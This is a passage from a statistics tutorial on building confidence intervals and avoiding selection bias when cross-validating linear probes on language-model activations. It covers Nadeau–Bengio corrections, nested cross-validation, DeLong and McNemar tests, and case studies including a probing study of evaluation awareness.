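Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2003 that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every population (summarised in Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024, *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*).

The proof rests on a short counting argument. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the probe classifies prompt $i$ correctly when that prompt is held out, and 0 otherwise, and let $m = n/K$ be the size of a fold. By symmetry, only three quantities describe how the results vary: the variance $\sigma^2$ of a single result, the covariance $\omega$ of two results in the same fold, and the covariance $\gamma$ of two results in different folds. The variance of the overall score is

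$$\frac{1}{n}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma.$$

An estimator that is unbiased for every population must combine products $e_i e_j$ (including squares), because variances and covariances are averages of such products. The average of $e_i e_j$ is a variance or covariance plus $\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the expected accuracy. To cancel $\mu^2$, the weights on the three kinds of product must add up to zero. To reproduce the variance, the weights must be $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$, which add up to one, so no unbiased estimator exists.

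One run of cross-validation gives one overall score. If the accuracies on all the folds are high, you can't tell from them whether the probe is accurate or the sample was lucky.

Even a tiny covariance between folds can matter, because there are many pairs of prompts. With 100 prompts and five folds, $\gamma$ has a weight of 0.80 and $\sigma^2$ only 0.01. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.005, the standard error in the example would rise from 3.4 points to 4.1.

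The theorem covers estimates that use only the results of a single run and work for every population. A researcher can get around it by assuming a value for the correlation or by fitting more probes to learn about it.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio took the first way. The two formulas for correlated fold scores imply that the true variance of the mean is $1/K + \rho/(1-\rho)$ times the expected value of $S^2$. Nadeau and Bengio set $\rho$ equal to the share of the data held out for testing, which gives

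$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) S^2 .$$

Suppose the researcher draws 25 random splits, each with 90 prompts for training and 10 for testing, and the 25 scores have a standard deviation of 10.5 points. The uncorrected standard error is 10.5/5, or 2.1 points. The corrected one is $10.5 \times \sqrt{1/25 + 10/90}$, or 4.1 points. Multiplying the corrected error by 2.06, the t-distribution value for 25 scores, gives a 95% interval of ±8.4 points. With 1,000 splits, the uncorrected standard error would drop to 0.3 points, but the corrected one would drop only to about 3.5 points, and adding more splits would never bring it below 3.5.

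The value chosen for $\rho$ is a guess, though a sensible one for random splits. Two random test sets of 10 prompts out of 100 share one prompt on average, and for a fixed probe this overlap alone makes the correlation exactly 10%. The guess leaves out the extra correlation from shared training prompts.

Researchers also apply the formula to ordinary K-fold cross-validation, where the test sets don't overlap and this justification doesn't apply. For the five folds in the example, the factor is 1/5 + 20/80, or 0.45. This gives a standard error of 3.8 points and an interval from 76% to 98%, considerably wider than the Wilson interval.

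Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested the correction and twelve other methods on 19 regression and classification problems. They could get as many fresh examples of each problem as they needed, either by generating them or by drawing them from a very large dataset. For each combination of problem, learning method and sample size, they built intervals on 500 separate datasets and measured the true error on 100,000 further examples. Their averages leave out three regression problems on which every method failed. The correction worked very well when each split held out 10% of the data. Larger test sets left too little data for training, which biased the scores. They recommend at least 25 splits and prefer the correction for datasets of more than about 100 examples.

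One of their tests resembles probing. It used 500 examples with up to 6,400 input variables, and either a random forest or a logistic regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero. Coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) stayed stable as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging for probes with an L2 penalty, but the test didn't include them, and all the examples in the benchmark were independent.

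In Roth's comparison, the corrected interval contained the held-out AUROC 76% of the time for logistic regression. A cruder interval, 1.96 times the standard deviation across folds without dividing by $\sqrt K$, did so 87% of the time. Roth considers it the best of six. But a perfect interval might score only about 83% in this test, so the cruder interval is probably somewhat too wide, and the corrected interval is less deficient than its 76% makes it seem.

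### Fitting more probes to measure the variance

For 100 examples or fewer, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend two methods that need hundreds of fits. That many fits would take a lot of compute for a large neural network, but usually take little for a linear probe on stored activations.

The simpler of the two is the conservative Z, also by Nadeau and Bengio. The researcher divides the 100 prompts at random into two halves and computes a score within each half by averaging over random splits. The halves share no prompts, so the two scores are independent, and the squared difference between them is on average twice the variance of one score. She repeats this for $R$ random divisions and computes

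$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{2R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(\text{score}_{r,1} - \text{score}_{r,2}\big)^2 .$$

This standard error applies to the average score from random splits of the full set. A score from 50 prompts normally varies more than one from 100, so the interval tends to be too wide, hence the name. The cruder rule in Roth's comparison has the same name but is a different method. The recommended 25 divisions with 10 splits each require 510 fits.

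The other method, by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, goes by the name of nested cross-validation. That name usually refers to an inner cross-validation that chooses the penalty or the layer. Here the inner one makes no choices and only supplies a second score to compare with the first:

1. Hold out one of the five folds, which has 20 prompts.
2. Run four-fold cross-validation on the other 80 prompts to get an inner score.
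3. Train a probe on all 80 and test it on the 20 held-out prompts.
4. Square the difference between the two scores, and subtract the sampling variance of a score from 20 prompts.
5. Average the results over all five folds and over many reshuffles.

The scores in steps 2 and 3 differ because the inner score is an imperfect estimate of the probe's accuracy and because 20 prompts are a noisy test. Subtracting the noise of the test leaves the error in the cross-validation estimate, which the researcher wants to know.

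A single fold gives a poor estimate of this. Suppose the inner score is 86% and the held-out score is 75%. The squared difference is 121, the sampling variance is about 99, and the remaining 22 is the square of a 4.7-point error. If another fold has an inner score of 88% and a held-out score of 85%, the same calculation gives 9 − 67 = −58, a negative variance. Many reshuffles are therefore essential, and the recommended minimum of 25 takes 625 fits. The method also rescales the result, because each inner cross-validation used only four-fifths of the data. It corrects the score for the smaller training sets too. If the standard error is below the binomial value or above $\sqrt K$ times that value, the method uses the nearer limit.

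Bates and colleagues argue that the interval covers the accuracy of the specific probe trained on all the data, but they have no formal proof. In the benchmark, coverage at 100 and 500 examples was very accurate, with intervals slightly wider than necessary. With only three reshuffles, coverage was worse for some complex models, especially neural networks, where nearly every standard error ended up at one of the limits.

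### Central-limit intervals for cross-validation

Bayle and colleagues proved that an interval that takes much less computation is valid for large samples. Its standard error is the standard deviation of all $n$ held-out results, pooled across folds, divided by $\sqrt n$. For accuracy, each result is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. This gives exactly the simple binomial interval again, 80.4% to 93.6% for the example.

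The theorem is compatible with the result of Bengio and Grandvalet because it concerns a different target. Its interval covers the average accuracy of the five probes trained during cross-validation. If an unlucky sample makes all five probes poor, this target falls too, so the interval doesn't need to allow for that. An interval for the average accuracy over all possible training sets, or for the accuracy of a sixth probe trained on all the data, has to include additional uncertainty.

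The proof also requires the training method to be stable, meaning that changing one training example has little effect on the predictions. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that the intervals generally performed well, though they covered the true error somewhat less often than they should. The intervals did much worse with decision trees, which can change a great deal when a single example changes. Leave-one-out versions also did noticeably worse on small datasets. A probe with a reasonable penalty is probably closer to stable, but a barely penalised probe with 8,192 inputs and 80 examples might not be.

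### The bootstrap with a fixed probe

With a separate test set, the researcher can train the probe just once. She draws a sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, and recomputes the score from the stored predictions. She repeats this a few thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting scores are the ends of a 95% interval.

This is a slow way to get the binomial interval for plain accuracy. It is more useful for balanced accuracy or for the false-positive rate at a threshold chosen beforehand, because the same few lines of code work for any score. The interval describes only this one probe, so in the earlier example with eight training prompts it would have left out the variation between training sets.

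The benchmark includes a normal interval from a single held-out set, which is closely related to this bootstrap, but not the bootstrap itself. When the held-out set was 10% of the data, the interval's coverage fell short of 95% by about 4 points on average. The intervals were also clearly wider than those from the Nadeau–Bengio correction, because the test set was so small.

Rerunning the whole cross-validation on each bootstrap sample is a bad idea because the sample contains duplicates, and a duplicate can end up in both the training part and the test part. With 100 prompts and five folds, a test prompt has a copy in the training part 55% of the time. A weakly penalised probe that fits its training data perfectly will classify all of these correctly, so a true accuracy of 87% would be measured as about 94%. Roth tried this method on tabular data and found coverage of 67% for logistic regression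 and only 22% for decision trees. Duplicates are a likely cause, since decision trees memorise their training examples easily.

### Intervals for AUROC

Pairs that share an example aren't independent, so treating the 2,500 pairs in the invented example as separate tests would make the AUROC's error bar far too small.

DeLong's method uses one number per example instead. For each positive example, compute the share of negatives that score below it. For each negative, compute the share of positives that score above it. If $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the sample variances of these two lists of shares, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the numbers of positives and negatives, then

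$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{n_0}.$$

The small test set from the beginning has positives at 2.1 and −0.2, negatives at 0.5, −0.6, −1.0 and −1.7, and an AUROC of 0.875. The shares are 1 and 0.75 for the positives, and 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 for the negatives. Both terms equal 0.0156, so the standard error is 0.18 and the 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 1.22. Six examples are too few for a useful estimate, and an upper limit above 1 is a sign that the normal approximation has failed.

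Resampling the positives and negatives separately with the fixed-probe bootstrap keeps the confidence limits between 0 and 1. If the probe ranks every positive above every negative, both methods give a standard error of zero, even with ten examples, which understates the uncertainty.

These formulas apply to one probe on one test set. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left AUROC out of their benchmark, but they note that the Nadeau–Bengio correction and the conservative Z could in principle handle it, since both need only one score per split. The nested method of Bates and colleagues couldn't handle AUROC, because it needs a separate result for each example.

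### Comparing two probes

Suppose the researcher also cross-validates a difference-of-means probe on the same folds, and it gets 82 out of 100 right, against 87 for logistic regression. The Wilson intervals, 73% to 88% and 79% to 92%, overlap heavily. But the researcher tested both probes on the same prompts, easy and hard, and comparing two separate intervals doesn't account for this.

Suppose a logistic regression probe and a difference-of-means probe are tested on the same 100 prompts. Both are right on 79 and both are wrong on 10. Logistic regression alone is right on 8, and the difference of means alone is right on 3. McNemar's test uses only these 11 disagreements. If the two probes were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about 23% of the time. This is weak evidence that logistic regression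 is better.

A five-point lead can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on how often the probes disagree. If the disagreements had split 5 to 0, the probability would have been 6%, and if they had split 25 to 20, 55%. With $b$ and $c$ disagreements in favour of each probe, an approximate 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

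which here is 5 ± 6.4 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different prompts would have given ±10.

For AUROC, DeLong's test makes the same kind of comparison, using the difference between the two probes' shares on each example. Both tests are well justified when two already trained probes are evaluated on the same separate test set. With cross-validated predictions, they don't account for the correlation between folds, so a p-value just under 0.05 deserves some suspicion.

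In brain imaging, many researchers instead run a paired t-test on the fold scores of two classifiers. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, show how much the result can depend on the cross-validation setup. They trained a logistic regression on each training set, then made one classifier by adding a random vector to its weights and another by subtracting the same vector, so neither had a built-in advantage. They did this on three datasets of 444 to 1,000 people each, using 2 to 50 folds and 1 to 10 repetitions.

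More folds and more repetitions generally gave smaller p-values. In the dataset used to predict children's sex from brain anatomy, going from one repetition to ten raised the share of "significant" differences by 49 percentage points on average. The t-test with a Nadeau–Bengio-type correction was more conservative, but its results still depended on the setup. Results from McNemar's and DeLong's tests, which need only one round of cross-validation, varied less with the number of folds.

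Some of these significant results may reflect real differences. The random vector stays the same throughout a comparison, so adding it may produce a slightly better classifier than subtracting it. But repeating cross-validation adds no new people to the dataset, so a large rise in significant results from repetition alone must come from treating correlated scores as independent.

Jafrasteh and colleagues also compared five ordinary classifiers in pairs, using all 100 combinations of four tests and 25 cross-validation setups. On the children's data, every pair except possibly random forests and logistic regression differed significantly under at least one combination, but no pair did under all 100. So a researcher who tries several combinations can usually find one that favours the preferred classifier. Jafrasteh and colleagues advise using McNemar's or DeLong's test consistently, or deciding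 on a minimum gain, such as 5 points, that counts as a real improvement.

To show that one training method is better than the other in general, the researcher again needs several training sets. In the example with thousands of labelled prompts, she could train both kinds of probe on each of the ten sets of eight prompts and compute the difference in accuracy for each set. Because the training sets have no prompts in common and the test set is large, an ordinary paired t-test on these ten differences is reasonable.

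## Choosing the layer and the penalty without inflating the score

So far, the researcher with 100 prompts has used one middle layer and one weak penalty. In practice, she would probably try all 80 layers and several penalties, then keep the combination with the best cross-validated score. That combination is usually both good and lucky, so its score is too high, even though she never tested a probe on its own training prompts.

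### What researchers choose by looking at scores

Besides the layer, researchers choose how to handle the tokens. The research group EleutherAI compared several methods on two collections of classification tasks. Averaging over all tokens scored higher than using the last token on one collection and lower on the other. An "attention probe", which learns how much weight to give each token, mostly beat averaging but was not clearly better than using the last token on the second collection. Averaging probes also scored higher with one standard optimiser than with another. No method is best everywhere, so researchers may be tempted to try them all.

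The penalty and the type of probe add more options. A researcher who tries 80 layers, three ways of handling tokens, and 11 probes (logistic regression with ten different penalties, plus a difference of means) has 80 × 3 × 11 = 2,640 candidates. Some choices are easy to overlook, such as dropping a troublesome batch of prompts or switching from accuracy to AUROC after seeing both.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

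Let $A_j$ be the true accuracy at layer $j$ and $\hat A_j = A_j + \varepsilon_j$ the measured accuracy, where the error $\varepsilon_j$ is zero on average for a layer picked in advance. Picking the layer with the highest $\hat A_j$ favours layers with positive errors, so the measured accuracy of the chosen layer is too high on average.

If none of 20 layers carries any information about truth, every probe is right half the time on average, and with 100 prompts each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the best layer will score about 59%, which is 9 points too high.

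Errors at different layers are not independent, because the researcher tests every layer on the same prompts. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, we can write

$$\varepsilon_j = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_j\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error and $Z$ and the $Z_j$ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part $Z$ raises or lowers all the layers together, so it has no effect on which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts $Z_j$ cause inflation, which is

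$$\text{inflation} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k .$$

Here $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal variables. With 20 layers, a correlation of 0.9 and a standard error of 5 points, the inflation is 5 × 0.316 × 1.87, or about 3 points. The table gives the inflation in points for the same standard error.

| Candidates | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
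| 5 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 80 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| 480 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 4.8 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, so cutting the list from 80 layers to 20 helps less than one might hope. The correlation matters more, and the researcher can estimate it from how often two probes disagree. For two fixed probes that have the same accuracy $p$ and disagree about correctness on a share $d$ of the prompts (one right, the other wrong),

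$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

At 50% accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 means the probes disagree on only 5 prompts out of 100. Probes on neighbouring layers may well agree that closely, but probes on layers far apart probably won't.

The table shows the worst case, in which all candidates are equally good. Suppose there are only two layers, with independent errors and a standard error of 5 points each. If both are equally accurate, the selected layer's score is 2.8 points too high on average. If one is truly 10 points better, the average inflation drops to 1.0 point, because the better layer usually scores higher even without a lucky error. The worse layer still scores higher about 8% of the time, so selecting on noisy scores also lowers the selected layer's true accuracy on average.

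### Nearly fifty pipelines on relabelled brain scans

Varoquaux showed how large this effect can be with standard methods on real recordings. The data came from a functional MRI study by Haxby and colleagues, in which one person looked at faces and places during 12 scanning sessions. Varoquaux swapped the two labels in every other session. Any pattern that indicated a face in one session indicated a place in the next, so the expected accuracy was 50%.

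He then ran nearly 50 ordinary decoding pipelines on these data. Each used a support vector machine or logistic regression. Some also kept only the 100 to 2,000 most informative voxels, smoothed the images by 2, 4 or 6 millimetres, or did both. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The best pipeline reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. A researcher who had only four sessions and reported only the best pipeline could have claimed a strong result even though the data contained no real effect.

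Selection among pipelines explains only part of the 71%. The average score over all pipelines also varied considerably between subsets of sessions, which corresponds to the shared error $Z$ in the formula. Varoquaux suggests this may be because the person's attention fluctuated or because strongly correlated scans represented the two conditions poorly. Trying fewer pipelines would remove only the part of the error that differs between them.

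### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat selection as part of training and repeat it whenever the training data change. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested this on simulated gene-activity data with 40 samples and 6,000 random measurements per sample, proportions close to those of a small probing dataset. The two classes did not differ, so the true error rate was 50%.

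One of Varma and Simon's classifiers, shrunken centroids, is related to the difference-of-means probe but pulls the class means towards the overall mean. They tuned the amount of shrinkage by ten-fold cross-validation, and the lowest error was below 30% in 18.5% of the simulated datasets. With a support vector machine that had two settings to tune, it was below 30% in 38% of them. A set of 40 independent guesses has an error rate that low only about 0.3% of the time. Tuning clearly accounts for much of the difference, but not all of it, because cross-validated scores vary more than the scores of independent guesses.

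Choosing the inputs on the full dataset before cross-validation can be even worse. Varma and Simon cite earlier work where this gave error rates near zero on data with no real difference between the classes. A researcher would make the same mistake if she used all 100 prompts to find the 50 activation entries that best separate true from false statements, then cross-validated a probe on those entries.

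In nested cross-validation, an inner cross-validation makes all the choices and an outer one only scores the result. Suppose the researcher wants to choose among 80 layers and ten penalties, which makes 800 candidates:

1. Write down the candidates before looking at any scores.
2. Divide the 100 prompts into five outer folds, and set one fold of 20 prompts aside.
3. Divide the other 80 prompts into five inner folds of 16. For each of the 800 candidates, train on 64 prompts and test on 16, five times over, and average the scores.
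4. Take the candidate with the highest inner score, and train a probe with that layer and penalty on all 80 prompts.
5. Test this probe on the 20 prompts set aside, and record the score and the chosen layer.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five outer scores.
7. To get a probe for actual use, run the selection in step 3 once more on all 100 prompts, then train the winning candidate on all of them.

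Anything else the researcher learns from the data belongs inside the loop too. For instance, if she rescales the activations, she computes the means and variances from the current training prompts alone. Steps 2 to 6 take 20,005 fits and step 7 takes another 4,001, which is feasible for linear probes.

Say the five rounds turn out as follows (again with invented numbers):

| Outer fold | Chosen layer | Best inner score | Outer score |
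|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 92.5% | 90% |
| 2 | 41 | 91.3% | 80% |
| 3 | 38 | 90.0% | 95% |
| 4 | 40 | 92.5% | 80% |
| 5 | 62 | 90.0% | 85% |

The winning inner scores average about 91% and the outer scores average 86%. The researcher should report 86%. The inner scores are higher partly because each is the best of 800, but with so few prompts, chance could also explain some of the five-point gap.

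In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation gave error estimates very close to the error on independent test data, both when the classes had no real differences and when they differed in ten of the 6,000 measurements. They call the method "almost unbiased" because the probes in the outer loop train on slightly less data than the final probe.

With thousands of labelled prompts, a researcher can also avoid inflating the score by splitting the data once into three parts, training on the first, choosing on the second and reporting the score on the third. EleutherAI combined the two approaches, setting aside 20% of each dataset for testing and choosing among four penalties by five-fold cross-validation on the other 80%. This is nested cross-validation with only one outer split, so choosing the penalty doesn't inflate the score, but the score is noisy if the dataset is small.

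### When the outer folds choose different layers

The 86% in the example is the accuracy of the whole procedure of searching 800 candidates on about 80 prompts and training a probe with the winner, not the accuracy of layer 38. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Mervyn Stone with first clearly separating two uses of cross-validation, which he called "cross-validatory choice" (the inner loop) and "cross-validatory assessment" (the outer loop).

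The selected layer can therefore differ between outer folds without invalidating the score. The researcher should use the layer selected in step 7, even if it wasn't selected in any outer fold. If she instead picked the layer from outer fold 3 because that fold scored 95%, she would be using the outer scores to choose the layer, and they would no longer be a fair test.

The layer with the best inner score was between 38 and 41 in four of the five folds, so several layers in that range probably work about equally well. In fold 5 it was layer 62, which might be in another good region or might have scored best by chance. The researcher can check by comparing the inner scores for layers 40 and 62 in every fold. If they are always within a point or two of each other, the choice hardly matters. If the selected layers had been scattered from 5 to 75 and the outer scores had been poor, she would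 have learned that 80 prompts are not enough to choose a layer.

In that case she could take a layer from earlier work on the same network, or average the probe scores over a band of layers fixed in advance. Either approach leaves her fewer choices to make using her small dataset. To claim that layer 38 in particular reaches a certain accuracy, she has to fix that layer first and then test it on prompts she didn't use to choose it.

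### Reporting a curve and reporting its peak

Many probing papers plot accuracy against layer. No layer has been selected at this stage, so each point is a fair estimate for its layer, provided that the researcher fixed the penalty beforehand or chose it separately inside each training part. Reporting only the highest point in the abstract tends to inflate the score, and so does reading the maximum off the plot.

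A researcher studying how information about truth develops through the network should plot the probe's score at every layer, with error bars, and doesn't need to name a best layer. To report how well a probe can do when the layer is chosen using the data, she needs the nested score. She can draw it as a horizontal line on the same plot, where it will usually lie somewhat below the peak.

The position of the peak is uncertain too. Neighbouring layers share much of their error, so noise can produce a smooth bump that looks like a real rise and fall. To compare two layers, the researcher should use McNemar's test and not the error bars of the separate points. (Testing many layers this way also requires a correction for the number of tests.)

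### How much nesting matters

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show that tuning can make a classifier less accurate as well as bias its reported score. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with 64 examples and two inputs. On each dataset, they tuned a penalty and a separate scale for each input step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error. That error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because further tuning fitted the settings to chance patterns in the sample.

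They conclude that low variance is at least as important as low bias in a score used for choosing. If cross-validation underestimates every layer by 4 points, the best layer still scores highest, but a worse one may score highest if cross-validation overestimates it by 4 points and underestimates the best by 4. In the inner loop, researchers should therefore use the same folds for every candidate, so that much of the noise cancels, and repeat the splits a few times if they can.

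Cawley later reached a more relaxed conclusion in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018). Wainer and Cawley compared nested cross-validation with "flat" cross-validation, which uses the same scores to tune classifiers and to compare the tuned classifiers. They used 115 real two-class datasets and 12 learning algorithms, chose an algorithm on half of each dataset, and measured its accuracy on the other half.

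The flat and nested methods picked the same algorithm 71% of the time when choosing among the three that usually do best, compared with 33% for random choices. With all 12 algorithms, they picked the same one 62% of the time, compared with 8% for random choices. When they picked different algorithms, the two usually had similar accuracy, and the average difference was smaller than the ordinary error in estimating the accuracy of either one. Wainer and Cawley therefore consider nesting unnecessary for most people who just want a good classifier.

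Wainer and Cawley studied which algorithm to choose, not what accuracy to report, so their finding doesn't contradict the case for nesting. They agree that the flat score is too optimistic. Nesting wouldn't change the final probe in the 100-prompt example either, since step 7 uses ordinary cross-validation on all the data. A researcher who wants to publish the cross-validated accuracy needs the outer loop, but a company that needs a good probe and will test it on fresh prompts anyway can skip it.

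Wainer and Cawley also exclude studies that aim to show that one method beats another. Gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees) ranked first on average under flat cross-validation but third under nested cross-validation. It had three settings to tune, one more than the two methods closest to it in the ranking, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that the extra setting made it easier to overfit. Probe comparisons can easily go wrong in the same way. If a researcher tries one version of a difference-of-means probe and ten penalties for logistic regression at every layer, logistic regression has ten times as many chances to score well by luck.

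It is also unclear how closely the 115 datasets resemble probing data. None came from text classification with very many inputs, and every algorithm had at most three settings. A search over 80 layers varies only one setting, but changing the layer replaces all the inputs, so the search might behave more like a comparison of 80 algorithms.

Selection bias may disappear when researchers compare only a few stable models, according to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals from their structure. Comparing three penalties at one fixed layer might be such a case, since the resulting probes will often make nearly the same predictions.

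### Using a default penalty

The researcher can also avoid some of the choices. In their comparison of brain decoders, Varoquaux and colleagues tested this for the penalty, using the same decoding tasks and held-out halves as before. They compared four ways of setting it for support vector machines and logistic regressions. In two of them, they used inner cross-validation and then either retrained with the best value or averaged the best models from the different splits. In the other two, they fixed the penalty constant $C$ at 1 or at 1,000. A larger $C$ means a weaker penalty.

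With an L2 penalty, tuning generally gave no better accuracy than the default of $C = 1$. Accuracy was nearly the same over a wide range of penalties, so tuning could gain little, and noise in the inner scores could lead to a worse choice. Tuning and retraining did help on tasks where a strong signal or many examples already made accuracy high. Results were less clear for L1 penalties, which set many weights exactly to zero. The range of good values was narrower, and $C = 1{,}000$ performed poorly, while $C = 1$ and both kinds of tuning did well.

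Averaging the models from different splits made the weights more stable, which matters for interpreting the direction a probe finds. For L2 decoders, it also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points compared with the fixed penalties.

The default carries over to probes only if the activations have a comparable scale. In scikit-learn, the library Varoquaux and colleagues used, $C$ corresponds to $\alpha = 1/(2CN)$ in the logistic-regression formula given earlier. With 80 training prompts, $C = 1$ means an $\alpha$ of about 0.006. If the researcher multiplies every activation by ten, weights one-tenth as large give the same predictions, so the same $C$ gives a penalty 100 times weaker. The brain data had been rescaled to equal variance. Before relying on $C = 1$, she should rescale the activations the same way, computing the variances from the training prompts only.

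There is no comparable evidence for a default layer. The 2016 comparison covered only penalties, and accuracy can differ a lot between early, middle and late layers. For a small dataset, a reasonable compromise is to fix the penalty and pooling method and choose only the layer in the inner loop, which reduces the 800 candidates in the example to 80.

### Choosing on validation data across 113 datasets

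Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, show how to compare many probing methods without basing choices on the test data. They tested whether sparse autoencoders make better probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer vector of mostly zeros, in the hope that each entry is easier to interpret. The study used 113 two-class datasets and five ordinary probing methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, with ten settings for each method.

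The way they chose among the ten settings depended on the number of training examples:

| Training examples | How they chose the settings |
|---|---|
| up to 3 | highest AUROC on the training examples themselves |
| 4 to 12 | cross-validation, leaving out two examples at a time |
| 13 to 128 | six-fold cross-validation |
| more than 128 | one split, with 80% for training and 20% for validation |

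With two or three examples, there is little alternative to choosing by training AUROC. For L2 logistic regression with one example per class, this is harmless because the penalty changes only the length of the weight vector, not its direction, so every penalty gives the same test AUROC. The switch at 128 examples is more questionable. With 128 examples, cross-validation uses all of them to compare the settings, but with 129, only about 26 are used for validation, which makes the choice much noisier.

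This noise can't inflate the reported scores, though, because Kantamneni and colleagues always measured the final AUROC on separate test examples, at least 100 per dataset and 1,945 on average. A bad choice of settings makes the probe worse and lowers its test score.

They chose the method the same way. For each dataset, they took the method with the best validation AUROC and reported its test AUROC, once with only the ordinary methods available and once with sparse-autoencoder probes added. In the standard setting, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, a sparse-autoencoder probe had the best validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding these probes slightly lowered average test performance. If they had picked the method with the best test score, adding more methods could never have lowered the result, so even useless probes would have appeared to help.

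A comparison can also mislead when one kind of probe has more ways of handling tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder probes that pooled over all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. When they let both kinds of probe choose between last-token and pooled versions, with attention pooling for the ordinary probes, the share dropped to 8.7%.

They made some choices using the test data. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for all the main experiments because ordinary probes did best there. They also chose which autoencoders to use, and how many of their entries, by average test AUROC, which they acknowledge as a slight leak. Such a leak is small when one choice applies to many datasets. If each score had a standard error of 5 points and the datasets were independent, averaging over 113 of them would reduce the standard error to about 0.5. The inflation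 from taking the best of 20 options would then fall from 9 points to 0.9. Some of the datasets are closely related, so the true reduction is probably smaller, but choosing the best layer separately for each dataset on its test examples would have inflated the scores far more.

### Choosing six of 480 probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for a direction in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that separates test prompts from prompts in real use. They trained difference-of-means probes in six ways, varying the dataset or the contrast, at each of the 80 layers, for a total of 480 probes. For each of the six ways, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what language models know about themselves and their circumstances.

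The headline AUROCs, which range from 0.642 to 0.829, come from the same dataset that was used to choose the layers. Each is the best of 80 scores, so it is probably somewhat too high. Choosing the layers this way was still reasonable, because most of the probes had been trained on other data.

The appendix lists 400 validation entries for this dataset. If half are test prompts, an AUROC of about 0.82 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Taking the best of 80 equally good layers would inflate the score by about 0.05 if the errors were independent and by about 0.02 if their correlation were 0.9. Real differences between layers would reduce the inflation further. The probe Nguyen and colleagues went on to use scored 0.816, compared with 0.598 for a classifier based on the number of special characters, so selection can't explain most of its advantage.

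The top score of 0.829 is less reliable. It comes from a probe trained on 280 entries from the Situational Awareness Dataset itself, which the appendix describes as a 0.7 split. Since 280 is 70% of 400, the 400 validation entries may include the training entries. The probe that scored 0.816 was trained on 203 separately written questions, so it doesn't have this problem.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the most effective probes came from layers 23 and 24, even though the probes were trained on different data. This makes it more plausible that these layers are the best, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the team chose every layer using the same validation entries. A chance quirk of those entries could have favoured the same layers each time.

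They also set the classification threshold on the same validation data, then kept it unchanged for several other collections of benchmark questions and real user prompts. These collections are a fairer test of the layers and the threshold because they weren't used to choose either. However, they also used these collections to help choose which of the six probes to use afterwards, which leaves a small bias from taking the best of six.

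Nguyen and colleagues did not need new data to get a less biased headline figure. They could have chosen the layers on 200 of the validation entries and reported AUROCs on the other 200, after removing any used for training. The standard error would have risen from about 0.02 to 0.03, but the reported scores would no longer have been selected as the best of 80.

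## Examples that must be held out together

A held-out prompt is a fair test only if the probe has not trained on a very similar one. Suppose the researcher wrote her 100 prompts by filling in ten templates ten times each. For each test prompt, random five-fold cross-validation leaves about seven others from the same template in the training set. A probe that has learned the quirks of those templates will score well, but it will lose this advantage on statements worded differently.

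A group is a set of related examples that must stay on the same side of a split. Brain researchers group their data by run (a few minutes of uninterrupted scanning), session and subject. Groups in probe data are easier to miss, because the prompts are often stored in one file without labels showing which ones are related.

| Group in probe data | What its members share | Closest case in brain decoding |
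|---|---|---|
| Tokens of one document | Topic, style and earlier text | Successive scans in one run |
| Several responses sampled from one prompt | The prompt, and sometimes the activation itself | Repeated viewings of one picture |
| The two halves of a contrast pair | All the words except those that change the label | One person scanned under two conditions |
| Paraphrases and translations | The meaning | Different photographs of one object |
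| Prompts from one template | Wording and length | Trials from one session or subject |
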